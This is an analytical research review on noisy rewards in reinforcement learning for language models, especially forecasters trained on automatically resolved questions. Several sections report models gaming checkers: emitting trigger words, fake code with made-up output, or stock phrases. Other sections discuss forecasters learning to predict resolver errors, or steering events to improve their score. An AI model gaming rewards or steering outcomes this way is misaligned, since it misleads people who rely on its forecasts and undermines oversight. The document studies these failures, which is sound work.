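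The refined columns show the effect of Yang and colleagues' relabelling method, online label refinement. It works because accuracy on mislabelled problems also rises early in training, as what the model learns from correctly labelled problems carries over to similar ones. After a few passes through the data, the method replaces a label with the model's majority answer if that answer has been gaining support and has won earlier votes more often than any other. With half the labels wrong and active, more than 90% of the majority answers it selected were correct. Dropping either condition reduced that share by about 20 percentage points.

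Yang and colleagues also tried training only on the examples with the smallest losses. With 50% active errors, the average score fell to 18.1%, below the untrained model's score. In RLVR, a small loss often means that all the rollouts earned the same reward, so the method keeps questions that the model can't learn from.

### How much permanent errors cost

*Spurious Rewards* also trained on answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had got wrong, and reported accuracy within 5 points of training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these wrong answers and found that 8 were actually right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the correct answer in a different form.

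They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, and compared the labels with these lists using software and a second model. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 labels by hand and found none that were correct. A model trained on the cleaned set scored lower than one trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

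The wrong labels were easy to learn because they came from the model itself. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with these labels than with correct ones. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make.

In another experiment, training on random whole numbers as labels left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is surprising, because most random labels should match no rollout and so be inactive. A possible explanation is that GRPO magnifies the rare matches by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of 16 rollouts matches the label, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each matching rollout in a group where half match. Nearly all the updates would then come from these chance matches.

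A dataset in which every label is wrong is an extreme case. With 10% wrong labels, Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of 1.5 points, fairly close to Plesner and colleagues' results. The word "destructive" in Zhu and Kang's title fits the high error rates better than the low ones.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used permanent, active errors, replacing correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. They tested seven combinations of model and subject. With up to 30% wrong labels, the model in most combinations performed close to one trained on correct labels. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got noticeably worse when 50% or more of the labels were wrong.

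This result seems more favorable than Zhu and Kang's, partly because the standard is different. A model can keep most of its gains and still finish several points below one trained on correct labels. Rahman and colleagues also trained only on problems that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it could already sometimes find the correct answer to each one.

The paper attributes the difference between models to their training before reinforcement learning. On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with wrong labels as with correct ones, and its written reasoning often didn't support its answers, which suggests that it was memorising. A base Llama model trained first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions with full reasoning, improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the labels were wrong.

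Naturally occurring human errors in training data also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them (62%). They trained five models on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a corrected benchmark. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version. However, an error rate of 62% is far above the 5% or so of a good automated resolver.

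### Corrections and longer training

If errors are random and their rates are known, a team can correct the updates. Cai and colleagues (2025) adapted backward correction to RLVR. This method requires both error rates and becomes very noisy when $J$ is small. It only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel it if they didn't apply it afterwards. Their forward version requires only the false negative rate, which they estimate during training by rechecking about 10% of rejected answers with a small model. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.

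With real checkers, the benefits are smaller. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based checker. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which measures the error rates on a labelled sample, gained up to 6.7 points in maths.

These corrections don't work for permanent errors. Zhu and Kang gave the forward version the true error rate on data with 50% wrong labels, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. They also tried four other variants of the algorithm, and none gained more than 2 points across all the benchmarks. All five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. A correction based on an average error rate treats every question alike, so it can't single out the questions where the wrong answer is rewarded.

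Longer training is the other obvious remedy, since random errors should only slow learning. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on newly generated arithmetic problems for 500 steps, and with moderate random errors the models eventually reached nearly the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues' models hadn't caught up when training ended, and the researchers take no position on whether more steps would have been enough.

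In other studies, the gap remained. In one that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a rule-based checker that rejected some correct answers slowed learning early on, and the model finished at 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a second model corrected those rejections. Zhu and Kang stopped after three passes because they saw no further improvement. When training also penalises drift from the original model, accuracy in Rad and colleagues' equation levels off at a lower value for a less reliable checker, so longer training doesn't close the gap. More computation can therefore make up for random errors in favourable conditions, but nobody has shown that it makes up for permanent ones.

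### Errors that a model can trigger

Some checker errors depend on how the model writes its answer. Egashira and colleagues built such errors into a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B from about 20% to about 90%.

False negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting symbol, the models learned to avoid the symbol and then improved as usual. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

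False positives did lasting damage. In one version, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, so the models had nothing left to learn from and their accuracy plateaued. In other versions, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and otherwise reasoned mostly as before, and accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% when trained with a perfect checker.

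Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the trigger appears before training and whether answers containing it tend to be correct. They measure the second by averaging the advantages those answers would get from a perfect checker. A common trigger found mostly in bad answers leads to collapse, while one found mostly in good answers leads to a plateau. A rare trigger found in bad answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it, which is another case where an error doesn't affect on-policy training.

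A checker's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict how well the model will turn out. One experiment halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided errors taught the models to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides had roughly canceled out.

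Using a perfect checker on a tenth of the steps mostly fixed the plateaus. Preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger.

Gupta and Joshi list similar failures with real checkers. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". Another judge accepted empty answers, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on maths problems. However, a model can't exploit every kind of false positive. The original MBPP tests accept some faulty programs, which raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points.

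### What carries over to forecasting

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes no forecasting studies, so most of what follows is inference from how forecasting rewards work.

A wrong resolution permanently mislabels the whole question. Under both the Brier and the log score, higher forecasts earn more if the label is Yes and less if it is No, so a wrong label reverses the ranking of the rollouts' rewards. Subtracting the group average doesn't correct this, because the average comes from the same wrong label. Sampling 64 rollouts instead of 4 doesn't help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of an update in the wrong direction.

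Forecasting also lacks the protection that inactive labels provide in maths. A wrong Yes or No label is nearly always active, because some forecasts in the group are closer to it than others. The update disappears only if every rollout gives the same probability.

Open-ended questions are a partial exception. Suppose the recorded answer is the wrong prime minister, and no rollout gives that name. No rollout then earns the bonus for being correct, so that part of the reward has no effect. But OpenForecaster's reward also scores the stated probability, and since every rollout counts as wrong, the least confident one gets the highest reward. The model would learn to be less confident in answers that were right.

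The largest difference is that random errors move the best forecast, while in maths the correct answer stays the best one as long as $J$ is positive. Consider events that are certain to happen and a resolver that records 10% of them as No. With the Brier reward, a group of four forecasts has these advantages:

| Forecast | Correct Yes | False No | Average with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.055 | +0.245 | −0.025 |
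| 0.8 | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.005 |
| 0.9 | +0.025 | −0.075 | +0.015 |
| 1.0 | +0.035 | −0.265 | +0.005 |

The 90% forecast gets the highest average reward, although 100% is correct. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, a flip exactly reversed each advantage, so a few flips couldn't change which rollout scored higher overall. Here, a false No lowers the 100% forecast's reward about seven and a half times as much as a correct Yes raises it. $J$, which sets the speed of learning in maths, is the slope of the line relating $q$ to $r$ in forecasting.

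Therefore, if a model stays accurate despite wrong rewards, that is little evidence that its probabilities are right. If 10% of yes outcomes were recorded as no, and 10% of no outcomes as yes, a forecaster would learn to give 90% to certain events and 10% to impossible ones, but it would still be on the right side of 50% every time.

Existing forecasting experiments don't isolate this effect. *Curating the Future* reports that training on unfiltered questions made models worse, but its filter removed both flawed questions and questions that gave away their answers. Levy's arithmetic experiment added chance to the labels, not resolution errors. A team could test for the effect directly, with few resources, by taking questions with well-established outcomes and reversing 10% of the training labels at random. It would then compare the model's forecasts with those of a model trained on the original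 labels. If the inference is right, the most confident forecasts should move to about 90% and 10%, with little change in accuracy.

The collapses that Egashira and colleagues observed seem less likely in yes-or-no forecasting. Their models could trigger an error by how they wrote an answer, but the resolver in *Future-as-Label* never receives the forecasts, so nothing the model writes can affect how a question is resolved. OpenForecaster is more at risk because a small model judges whether each answer matches the recorded one. If the small model accepts vague answers, such as "a senior member of the governing party" in place of a name, the forecaster could learn to give vague answers with high confidence, which would raise its reward but make its forecasts less useful.

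## Predicting the resolver instead of the event

A resolver that never sees the forecasts can still make systematic mistakes. Suppose it often misses additions to sanctions lists but never misses an election result. A model trained on its labels earns more reward by learning this pattern in the resolver's errors and forecasting sanctions additions below their true probability.

### What counts as resolver prediction

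Let the two error rates vary from question to question. Then $e_1(x)$ is the probability that the resolver records No for an event that happened, given the information $x$ available at the time of the forecast, and $e_0(x)$ is the probability of a false Yes. The forecast with the highest average reward differs from the event's true probability by

$$r(x)-q(x)=e_0(x)\,(1-q(x))-e_1(x)\,q(x).$$

Resolver prediction means forecasting $r(x)$ where it differs from $q(x)$, which a model can do without any concept of a resolver. If the resolver's error rates are the same for every question, equally likely events still get equal forecasts. When the rates vary, the model gives a lower probability to whichever of two equally likely events the resolver is more likely to miss.

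Following the resolution criterion closely is different from predicting the resolver instead of the event. Bosse and colleagues warn their forecasting models that two reputable sources put Ukraine's debt at 1.84 billion and 7 billion hryvnia because they define it differently. They tell the models to focus on the source named in the criterion. If a question is about the International Monetary Fund's figure, that figure determines $y$, and a model that forecasts it is forecasting the event.

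*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the market settled as No. That was correct under the contract as written, and a trader who foresaw the department's silence would have predicted $y$ correctly. The contract's wording failed the people who cared about missiles, which is easy to confuse with a resolver error, though the resolver made no mistake here.

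Gil adds that the traders seem to have forecast the launch itself. People who consulted the prices therefore got useful information, and the traders bore the loss. Repeated training would remove this protection for those people, because a model that lost reward on many such contracts would learn to forecast the confirmation instead of the launch.

Ambiguous questions are closer to the problem here. Gil points out that when an arbiter has the final say, forecasters have to predict the arbiter's decision instead of the event. He treats this mainly as a burden on forecasters, which is significant only if the arbiter is unpredictable. With a trained model, a predictable arbiter is the greater worry, because the model can learn the arbiter's consistent habits, which harms whoever uses the forecasts. Human forecasters can also skip a question or explain that they are betting on the arbiter, but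 a model in training has to give a probability every time, and its reward doesn't depend on the explanation.

### The argument

The case for expecting resolver prediction has four steps:

1. The reward depends on the recorded resolution $z$, not on the event outcome $y$.
2. $z$ differs from $y$ more often, or in a different direction, for some recognisable kinds of question than for others.
3. The model can tell these kinds of question apart.
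4. Training therefore moves its forecasts towards $r(x)$, even where this takes them away from $q(x)$.

Step 1 is true by construction, since these systems learn about events only through a resolver. Whether the other steps hold depends on the resolver, the model and the amount of data.

### A sanctions list that searches miss

One of Bosse and colleagues' questions was whether the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its main sanctions list between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Only additions under two particular executive orders counted. The reliable way to check is to search OFAC's database, which most current agents struggle to do. A news report about new sanctions might not mention the executive order or give the full number of names. The Gemini agents got this question wrong by treating an empty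 search as a No. If all three gave the same answer, the tiebreaker was never used and the mistake went into the dataset.

Suppose a training set contains many questions like this one. To use invented numbers, each event has a 40% chance of happening, and the resolver misses half of the events that happen and records a false Yes for 1% of those that don't. In 100 such questions, on average, 40 events happen and the resolver records 20 of them, along with 0.6 false Yes answers. The forecast that earns the most reward on average is therefore 20.6%.

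| Question (invented numbers) | True chance | Events missed | Forecast with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well reported | 40% | 2% | 39.8% |
| Poorly reported | 40% | 50% | 20.6% |
| Well reported | 80% | 2% | 78.6% |
| Poorly reported | 80% | 50% | 40.2% |

A poorly reported event with an 80% chance gets about the same forecast as a well-reported event with a 40% chance.

Suppose four rollouts on one of the poorly reported 40% questions give forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Under the Brier reward, the 40% forecast would have the highest average reward of the four if the labels were correct, but with this resolver it has the lowest. Training also reinforces the reasoning behind the better-rewarded forecasts, so the model might learn to write that OFAC seldom acts before a deadline. That would look like a judgement about OFAC, but it would be rewarded only because the resolver's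 searches fail.

Average scores would barely reveal the problem. On these questions, moving the forecast from 40% to 20.6% improves the expected Brier score on the recorded labels by 0.038 and worsens it on the true outcomes by the same amount. If such questions make up 5% of a test set, the average score changes by only about 0.002. Training improved the *Future-as-Label* model's Brier score on its synthetic questions by 0.045, more than twenty times as much.

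### Do mistakes follow the type of question?

Bosse and colleagues found that the hardest questions for their resolvers were those whose answer is in a database the resolver has to search, and those where the resolver has to establish that something did not happen, though the news would probably not have covered it if it had. An example of the second type is whether the EU or Italy would finance, or publish a tender for, an East African extension of the Blue-Raman cable.

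Some of the resolver's tendencies also seem hard to change. Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept snippets even though the prompt included instructions to "Try extremely hard to find the resolution source" and not to stop at a snippet. Bosse and colleagues say that prompting does little to change the model's default behaviour, so users have to work with it. The prompt itself may help explain why the Gemini agents would have annulled no questions. Its only answer options are Yes and No, although it mentions annulment in passing.

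The hand check is much weaker evidence because it found only two wrong answers, too few to show whether errors cluster in particular topics or mostly run in one direction.

A real pattern in the world can also look like a habit of the resolver. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. They attribute this to institutions being slow, which is plausible, but some of those No labels may be events the resolver missed, because institutions publish many notices that few newspapers report. If a model learned to expect No, that would partly reflect how slow institutions are and perhaps also how often the resolver misses events, and the labels wouldn't show how much each contributed.

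Bosse and colleagues' forecasting models, which had not trained on these labels, gave average probabilities of 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. For missed events to explain this whole gap, the resolver would have to miss more than a fifth of the events that happened, which is above the 18% upper limit implied by the hand check. By this rough comparison, the models probably overestimated the chance of Yes, and training on these labels would have improved their forecasts overall. It could still have made their forecasts too low for poorly reported events.

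The gap between $r(x)$ and $q(x)$ can't be larger than the probability that the resolver gets question $x$ wrong, so the average gap can't be larger than the overall error rate. If the resolver gets 3% of answerable questions wrong, learning all of its errors would shift a model's forecasts by at most three percentage points on average. But if those errors all fall on a tenth of the questions, the error rate there is 30%, and the model could learn to give 70% to events that are certain to happen.

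Predicting crime from arrest data is a more extreme version of the same problem. Nobody has a complete list of crimes, so a model meant to predict crime may have to train on arrests. Whether an offence leads to an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol. Suppose 10% of residents in each of two districts commit a drug offence, and the police make arrests for 30% of these offences in one district and 10% in the other. A model trained on arrests would rate the first district as three times as risky, although the true rates are equal. Patrols have the same role here as press coverage in the sanctions example.

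The comparison with crime prediction makes forecasting look worse than it is. Many offences never lead to an arrest, while a decent resolver records most events correctly. Anyone can check a sanctions list later, but there is no complete list of offences. Crime predictions can also affect later arrests by directing patrols, whereas a forecast can't affect a resolver that never sees it.

### What the model can pick up on

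In a dataset with a single resolver, the model can learn which questions get fewer Yes labels than the evidence suggests without identifying the resolver. A question's topic and wording can reveal this, and the articles supplied with the question may be an even better guide. In *Future-as-Label*, the forecaster reads news from before the cutoff date, and the resolver reads news from after it. An agency that got little coverage before the cutoff will probably get little after it, so a shortage of earlier articles suggests that the resolver may find nothing.

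When a dataset combines several resolvers, the model could benefit from telling them apart. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied a related problem in three language datasets written by paid workers. When they added a code to each example identifying the worker who wrote it, the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on the other two datasets were under two points, and one of those gains could have been due to chance.

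The models could often recognise the most productive workers from the text alone. For the top five in CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, recognition scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. In MNLI, a much larger dataset written by 380 workers, the scores stayed below 0.5.

The models didn't always generalize to new workers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 points lower when the test questions came from workers absent from the training data. To check whether some workers simply wrote harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a productive worker's examples from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Difficulty alone would not explain this gain, so the models must have benefited from seeing how that worker wrote.

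However, those workers wrote the questions themselves, so their style was part of the model's input. A resolver usually contributes only a Yes or a No, so any clues to the resolver have to come from where the question came from. Lightning Rod Labs' earlier training set, for example, combined Polymarket questions with machine-generated ones. If the two kinds read differently, a model could learn a separate adjustment for each. Geva and colleagues' experiments don't show that forecasting models do this.

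Some resolver behaviour also seems hard to predict from a question. For example, when Wen and colleagues had language models predict disputes from a market's rules, the models did little better than guessing. But disputes depend partly on what traders later decide to do, which changes much more from month to month than whether newspapers cover technical notices.

### Why training favours the record

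If the model can recognise the pattern, a proper scoring rule rewards using it. Under the Brier score, reporting $q$ instead of $r$ adds an average of $(q-r)^2$ to the penalty on each question. The number of questions the model needs to detect the pattern depends mainly on the gap between $q$ and $r$. In the example where events have a 40% chance and the resolver misses half of those that happen, the expected share of Yes labels is two standard errors below 40% after about 17 similar questions. If the resolver missed only 10% of those events and recorded no false Yes answers, it would take nearly 600 questions, more than a tenth of the training questions in *Future-as-Label*.

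A model could therefore learn a resolver's strong habit quickly, but it might not distinguish a weak or irregular one from chance variation in outcomes. The calculation also assumes that the model treats the questions as similar. If the resolver's mistakes have many unrelated causes, such as a broken link in one case and a misread table in another, the model has little to generalise from.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on examples where they are confident of the answer.

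At least two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. The direct translator converts the system's knowledge into an answer people can understand, and the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

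When people label every training example correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so the labels don't favour either. But if a person makes a mistake, the human simulator fits the label better because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside, because the problem is already difficult with perfect labels. Training a forecaster on wrong resolutions is an example of this case. Forecasting the event corresponds to the direct translator, and forecasting the record corresponds to the human simulator. Wherever the two forecasts differ, forecasting the record earns a higher expected reward.

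The comparison is limited because Christiano and colleagues assume that the system already has accurate information about what happened to the diamond, and that the difficulty is getting it to report this. A forecaster may not have a better estimate than the one it reports. It could learn the low frequency of Yes labels for sanctions questions without forming an accurate estimate of how often the sanctions occur. Its estimates may also have been too low before this training, since most of the text it had learned from covers some events much more than others.

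Better labels also help more in forecasting than in the problem Christiano and colleagues address, because they want a method that works even when the AI understands things that no person can check. The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later received 197 proposals in a prize competition. Its *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One proposal is to penalise answers that change abruptly when events barely change. For example, a thief might put up a screen in front of the camera slightly faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer then changes abruptly, even though the thief was only slightly faster. The penalty can fail because the system may represent the world in a way that makes even true answers change abruptly. Forecasts often have a simpler solution, because someone can look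 up the sanctions list and correct the label. As the resolver improves, $r$ moves closer to $q$, and predicting the resolver becomes almost the same as predicting the event. The problem remains for events that no available source records.

### What a blind resolver prevents

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues write that because their resolver doesn't see the model's outputs, its errors "introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals". An endogenous reward here is one the model can create through its own behaviour, for example by writing an answer that persuades a judge to score it highly.

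They are right that their design prevents this. For any information $x$ and forecast $p$,

$$P(z=1\mid x,p)=P(z=1\mid x)=r(x).$$

The model can't persuade the resolver to record a Yes or find a phrase that triggers one. This rules out the plateaus and collapses that occurred when models could trigger a checker's errors. The target $r(x)$ also stays fixed during training, even as the forecasts change.

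However, the design doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are random, even though they are called "noise". The resolver doesn't see the forecast $p$, but it does see the question, which is part of $x$, so its errors can depend on the topic or wording. A model trained on its resolutions can learn to predict those errors, just as students can learn to write shorter essays for a teacher who always gives long ones lower marks, even if the marking is anonymous.

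Turtel and colleagues also contrast their resolver with language-model judges that assess an answer using only the information the forecaster had. Such judges can pass on their own biases, which a resolver can correct using evidence from later news. For example, a resolver biased towards predicting that a ceasefire would fail can change its answer if it finds a report that both governments have signed one. But later news doesn't help if it never mentions the event. The pipeline's filter for low-confidence answers would remove such cases only if the resolver treated finding nothing as weak evidence. Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents didn't do this on the sanctions question, although they used a different model and search system.

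The results on Metaculus questions are the best evidence that the *Future-as-Label* model learned more than the tendencies of its resolver, Gemini. Metaculus resolved those questions independently of Gemini, and training improved the Brier score more on them than on the questions Gemini resolved. If the model had mainly learned Gemini's mistakes, the improvement should have been smaller on Metaculus. The result is still weak evidence about how the model treats poorly reported events, because Metaculus questions may often concern well-reported events, and any competent resolver would usually resolve those correctly.

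### When the record is the right target

Some users need $r(x)$. A prediction market pays traders according to its recorded resolution, so a trading program should account for the resolver's likely mistakes. In the market on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin, a trader who expected a No resolution could profit even if the correct answer was Yes. But a bank that wants to know which of its customers might soon face sanctions needs the probability of the event itself. If it used $r(x)$ in the illustrative example, it would plan for a 21% risk when the true risk was 40%.

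Other questions have no answer apart from the ruling. On Manifold, a prediction market site where users write their own questions, one question is whether Saudi Arabia will abandon or vastly scale back its planned linear city by 2028. The question's author will decide whether a smaller version is modest enough to count, and admits thinking the project is unrealistic. If the city ends up at half its planned length, there may be no correct answer, which would leave only $r(x)$ defined and not $q(x)$. A sensible forecaster would take the author's opinion into account.

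Questions that should be annulled because a figure was never published are similar, since a model can only learn how the resolver handles missing data. Awards and court verdicts also depend on someone's decision, but they are different. If the question is whether a tennis player will be named player of the year, the announcement is the event, and a resolver can still record it incorrectly.

Some evaluations explicitly make the recorded resolution the target. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares language models with human forecasters, draws some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In its prompt for these questions, the model's task is to "predict the probability that the market will resolve as 'Yes'". In the paper's example, the question is whether the Cavendish banana will account for less than half of world banana exports before 2035. The example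 includes the original criterion about exports, but under the benchmark's own criterion, the question resolves to whatever outcome appears on its Metaculus page. A model that allowed for how Metaculus tends to resolve questions would therefore be following its instructions.

The instructions for the human forecasters treated the two targets as the same, asking for the probability that the answer would be "Yes" or that the question would end up "resolving positively". While a market question is unresolved, *ForecastBench* also scores forecasts against the crowd's current estimate, which rewards a third skill, predicting what other forecasters think.

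A model can also pick up expectations about the resolver from the crowd, without training on resolutions. On the market questions that people also answered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.133 without the crowd's forecast and 0.107 with it. The crowd's forecast includes what people know about the event and any allowance they make for how the site will rule. Most of the improvement probably comes from their knowledge of the event, but the scores can't separate the two.

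If a team reworded the prompt to ask whether the event would happen but kept the same recorded resolutions, some of them wrong, $r(x)$ would still earn the highest average reward. A model could in principle give two probabilities, one for the event and one for a Yes resolution. To learn how they differ, it would need some questions whose outcomes someone had checked independently of the resolver.

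## When forecasts or forecasters affect the resolution

A forecast can help cause the outcome a resolver later records. For example, if a newspaper publishes a high probability that a bank will face a run, customers may withdraw their money because of it. The chance of a Yes label then depends on the forecast $p$ as well as the information $x$, even if the resolver never sees the forecast. The resolver can also use forecasts as evidence, and people who bet on the answer can influence the ruling.

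### Forecasts that change the event

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $f(p)$ be the probability that an event happens after somebody publishes the forecast $p$. The forecast is performatively stable if $f(p)=p$. It is then the best forecast for the situation it creates, and retraining on the resulting outcomes would not change it.

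There can be more than one stable forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run, with

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
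| 90% | 90% |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all meet the definition. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and repeatedly retrains its model on what happened after its last forecasts. If the forecast differs even slightly from 60%, retraining moves it further away. If it starts at 50%, the next forecast is 47.6%, and after ten rounds it is below 12%. If it starts at 70%, it rises towards 90%. The initial forecast therefore determines whether these banks end up with a 10% or a 90% risk of a run.

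The resolver makes no mistakes here. Both end points are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so calibration and Brier scores can't be used to tell which one is better for the banks' customers.

A forecaster that took its own influence into account could do more harm. Its expected Brier score is

$$(p-f(p))^2+f(p)\,(1-f(p)).$$

The second term is outcome chance, which a forecaster normally can't change but here can reduce by pushing the event towards certainty. In the bank example, the best expected score comes from forecasting 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6%. That score is 0.054, better than the 0.09 expected from either honest forecast.

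Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which the best-scoring forecast is not the honest one. For yes-or-no questions, they construct rules that make the best-scoring forecast's error as small as desired, provided that forecasts' influence on events has a known limit. But these rules penalise the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as desired.

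Whether training rewards such steering depends on how it assigns credit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, because each round treats the outcomes as fixed. GRPO on real events should behave similarly. All the rollouts on a question share one label, so a more predictable event raises the reward of the whole group, and subtracting the group average removes most of that gain. A method could reward steering if it published a single forecast and compared that forecast's reward with the average on other questions.

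*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can have a much higher loss than the best achievable model, which is a reason to aim for more than stability if the goal is low loss. However, a forecaster may achieve that lower loss by making events happen.

Offline training on past questions can't create this feedback, because the events are over before the model makes its forecasts. Online training could, but only if somebody acts on the forecasts before the questions resolve. In FutureWorld, for example, agents forecast the next day's events, which leaves little time to act. The risk is greatest in deployment, and it affects later training if a team retrains on events that its published forecasts influenced. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) calls self-fulfilling AI forecasts a "critical risk" but doesn't measure how often they occur. No published study seems to document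 a language-model forecaster changing an event in this way. Keeping training forecasts private until their questions resolve would prevent them from affecting the outcomes.

### Forecasts that reach the resolver

A resolver that searches the web may find forecasts and treat them as evidence of what happened. In Kota's experiment, old forecasts misled the models in this way on the S&P 500 question. In Wen and colleagues' study of disputed markets, the models could search for anything published before UMA's decision, which could have included the market's price and the traders' arguments. Some of the models' agreement with UMA may therefore have come from following the traders.

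If the resolver reads the model's published forecasts, they can become self-fulfilling in the record without affecting the event itself. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening. The resolver finds reliable news 70% of the time and otherwise records Yes whenever the published forecast is above 50%. The event is then labeled Yes 28% of the time if the forecast is below 50%, and 58% of the time if it is above. A model retrained on these labels could settle at either 28% or 58%, and either forecast would match the record but be wrong about the event's actual 40% chance.

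This loop can occur only if the team publishes the forecasts before the resolver searches, so it arises in deployment and some forms of online training. A milder version occurs in offline training, when the resolver reads other people's old forecasts. If the model's prompt contains the same market price that the resolver relied on, the model can earn a high reward by copying that price.

A model that sees a market price can score well by copying it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a language-model forecasting system, examines a set of *ForecastBench* questions on which the benchmark's best model had a Brier score of 0.109. The market price in that model's prompt would have scored better by itself, at 0.096. The AIA system blocks the largest prediction-market sites from its searches. A resolver could do the same, though its searches would still return news articles that quote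 the odds.

### The same model as forecaster and resolver

A forecaster and a resolver built from the same base model can make the same mistakes even if neither has access to the other's answer. For example, both might treat an announced peace agreement as signed. The resolver has access to later news, but that won't correct a misreading of the resolution criterion.

Suppose each gets 10 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. With independent errors, they would agree on about 82 questions. But if they share eight of those ten errors, they agree on 96, even though each is right on only 90. There is just one wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, so whenever both are wrong, they agree. If $a$ is each one's error rate and $c$ is the share of questions that both get wrong, they agree with probability

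$$1-2a+2c.$$

This is higher than their accuracy, $1-a$, once they share more than half of their errors.

A forecaster that shares a resolver's mistaken assumption can score better than a more accurate one. For example, a dataset might contain 100 similar questions on whether two governments will sign an agreement. The governments sign one in 20 cases and only announce one in another 30. A resolver that counts announcements as signings records 50 Yes answers. On those labels, a forecaster that makes the same assumption and predicts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while one that reads the criterion correctly and predicts 20% gets 0.34. Against the true outcomes, the first forecaster still scores 0.25, but the second scores 0.16. Training on the resolver's labels would therefore reinforce the mistaken reading.

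This problem can arise without published forecasts, so it can occur as easily in offline training as in online training or deployment. A frozen resolver at least keeps the target fixed. If a team instead used each new version of the forecaster as the resolver, the target could change too, because the new resolver might retain what it had learned from earlier labels.

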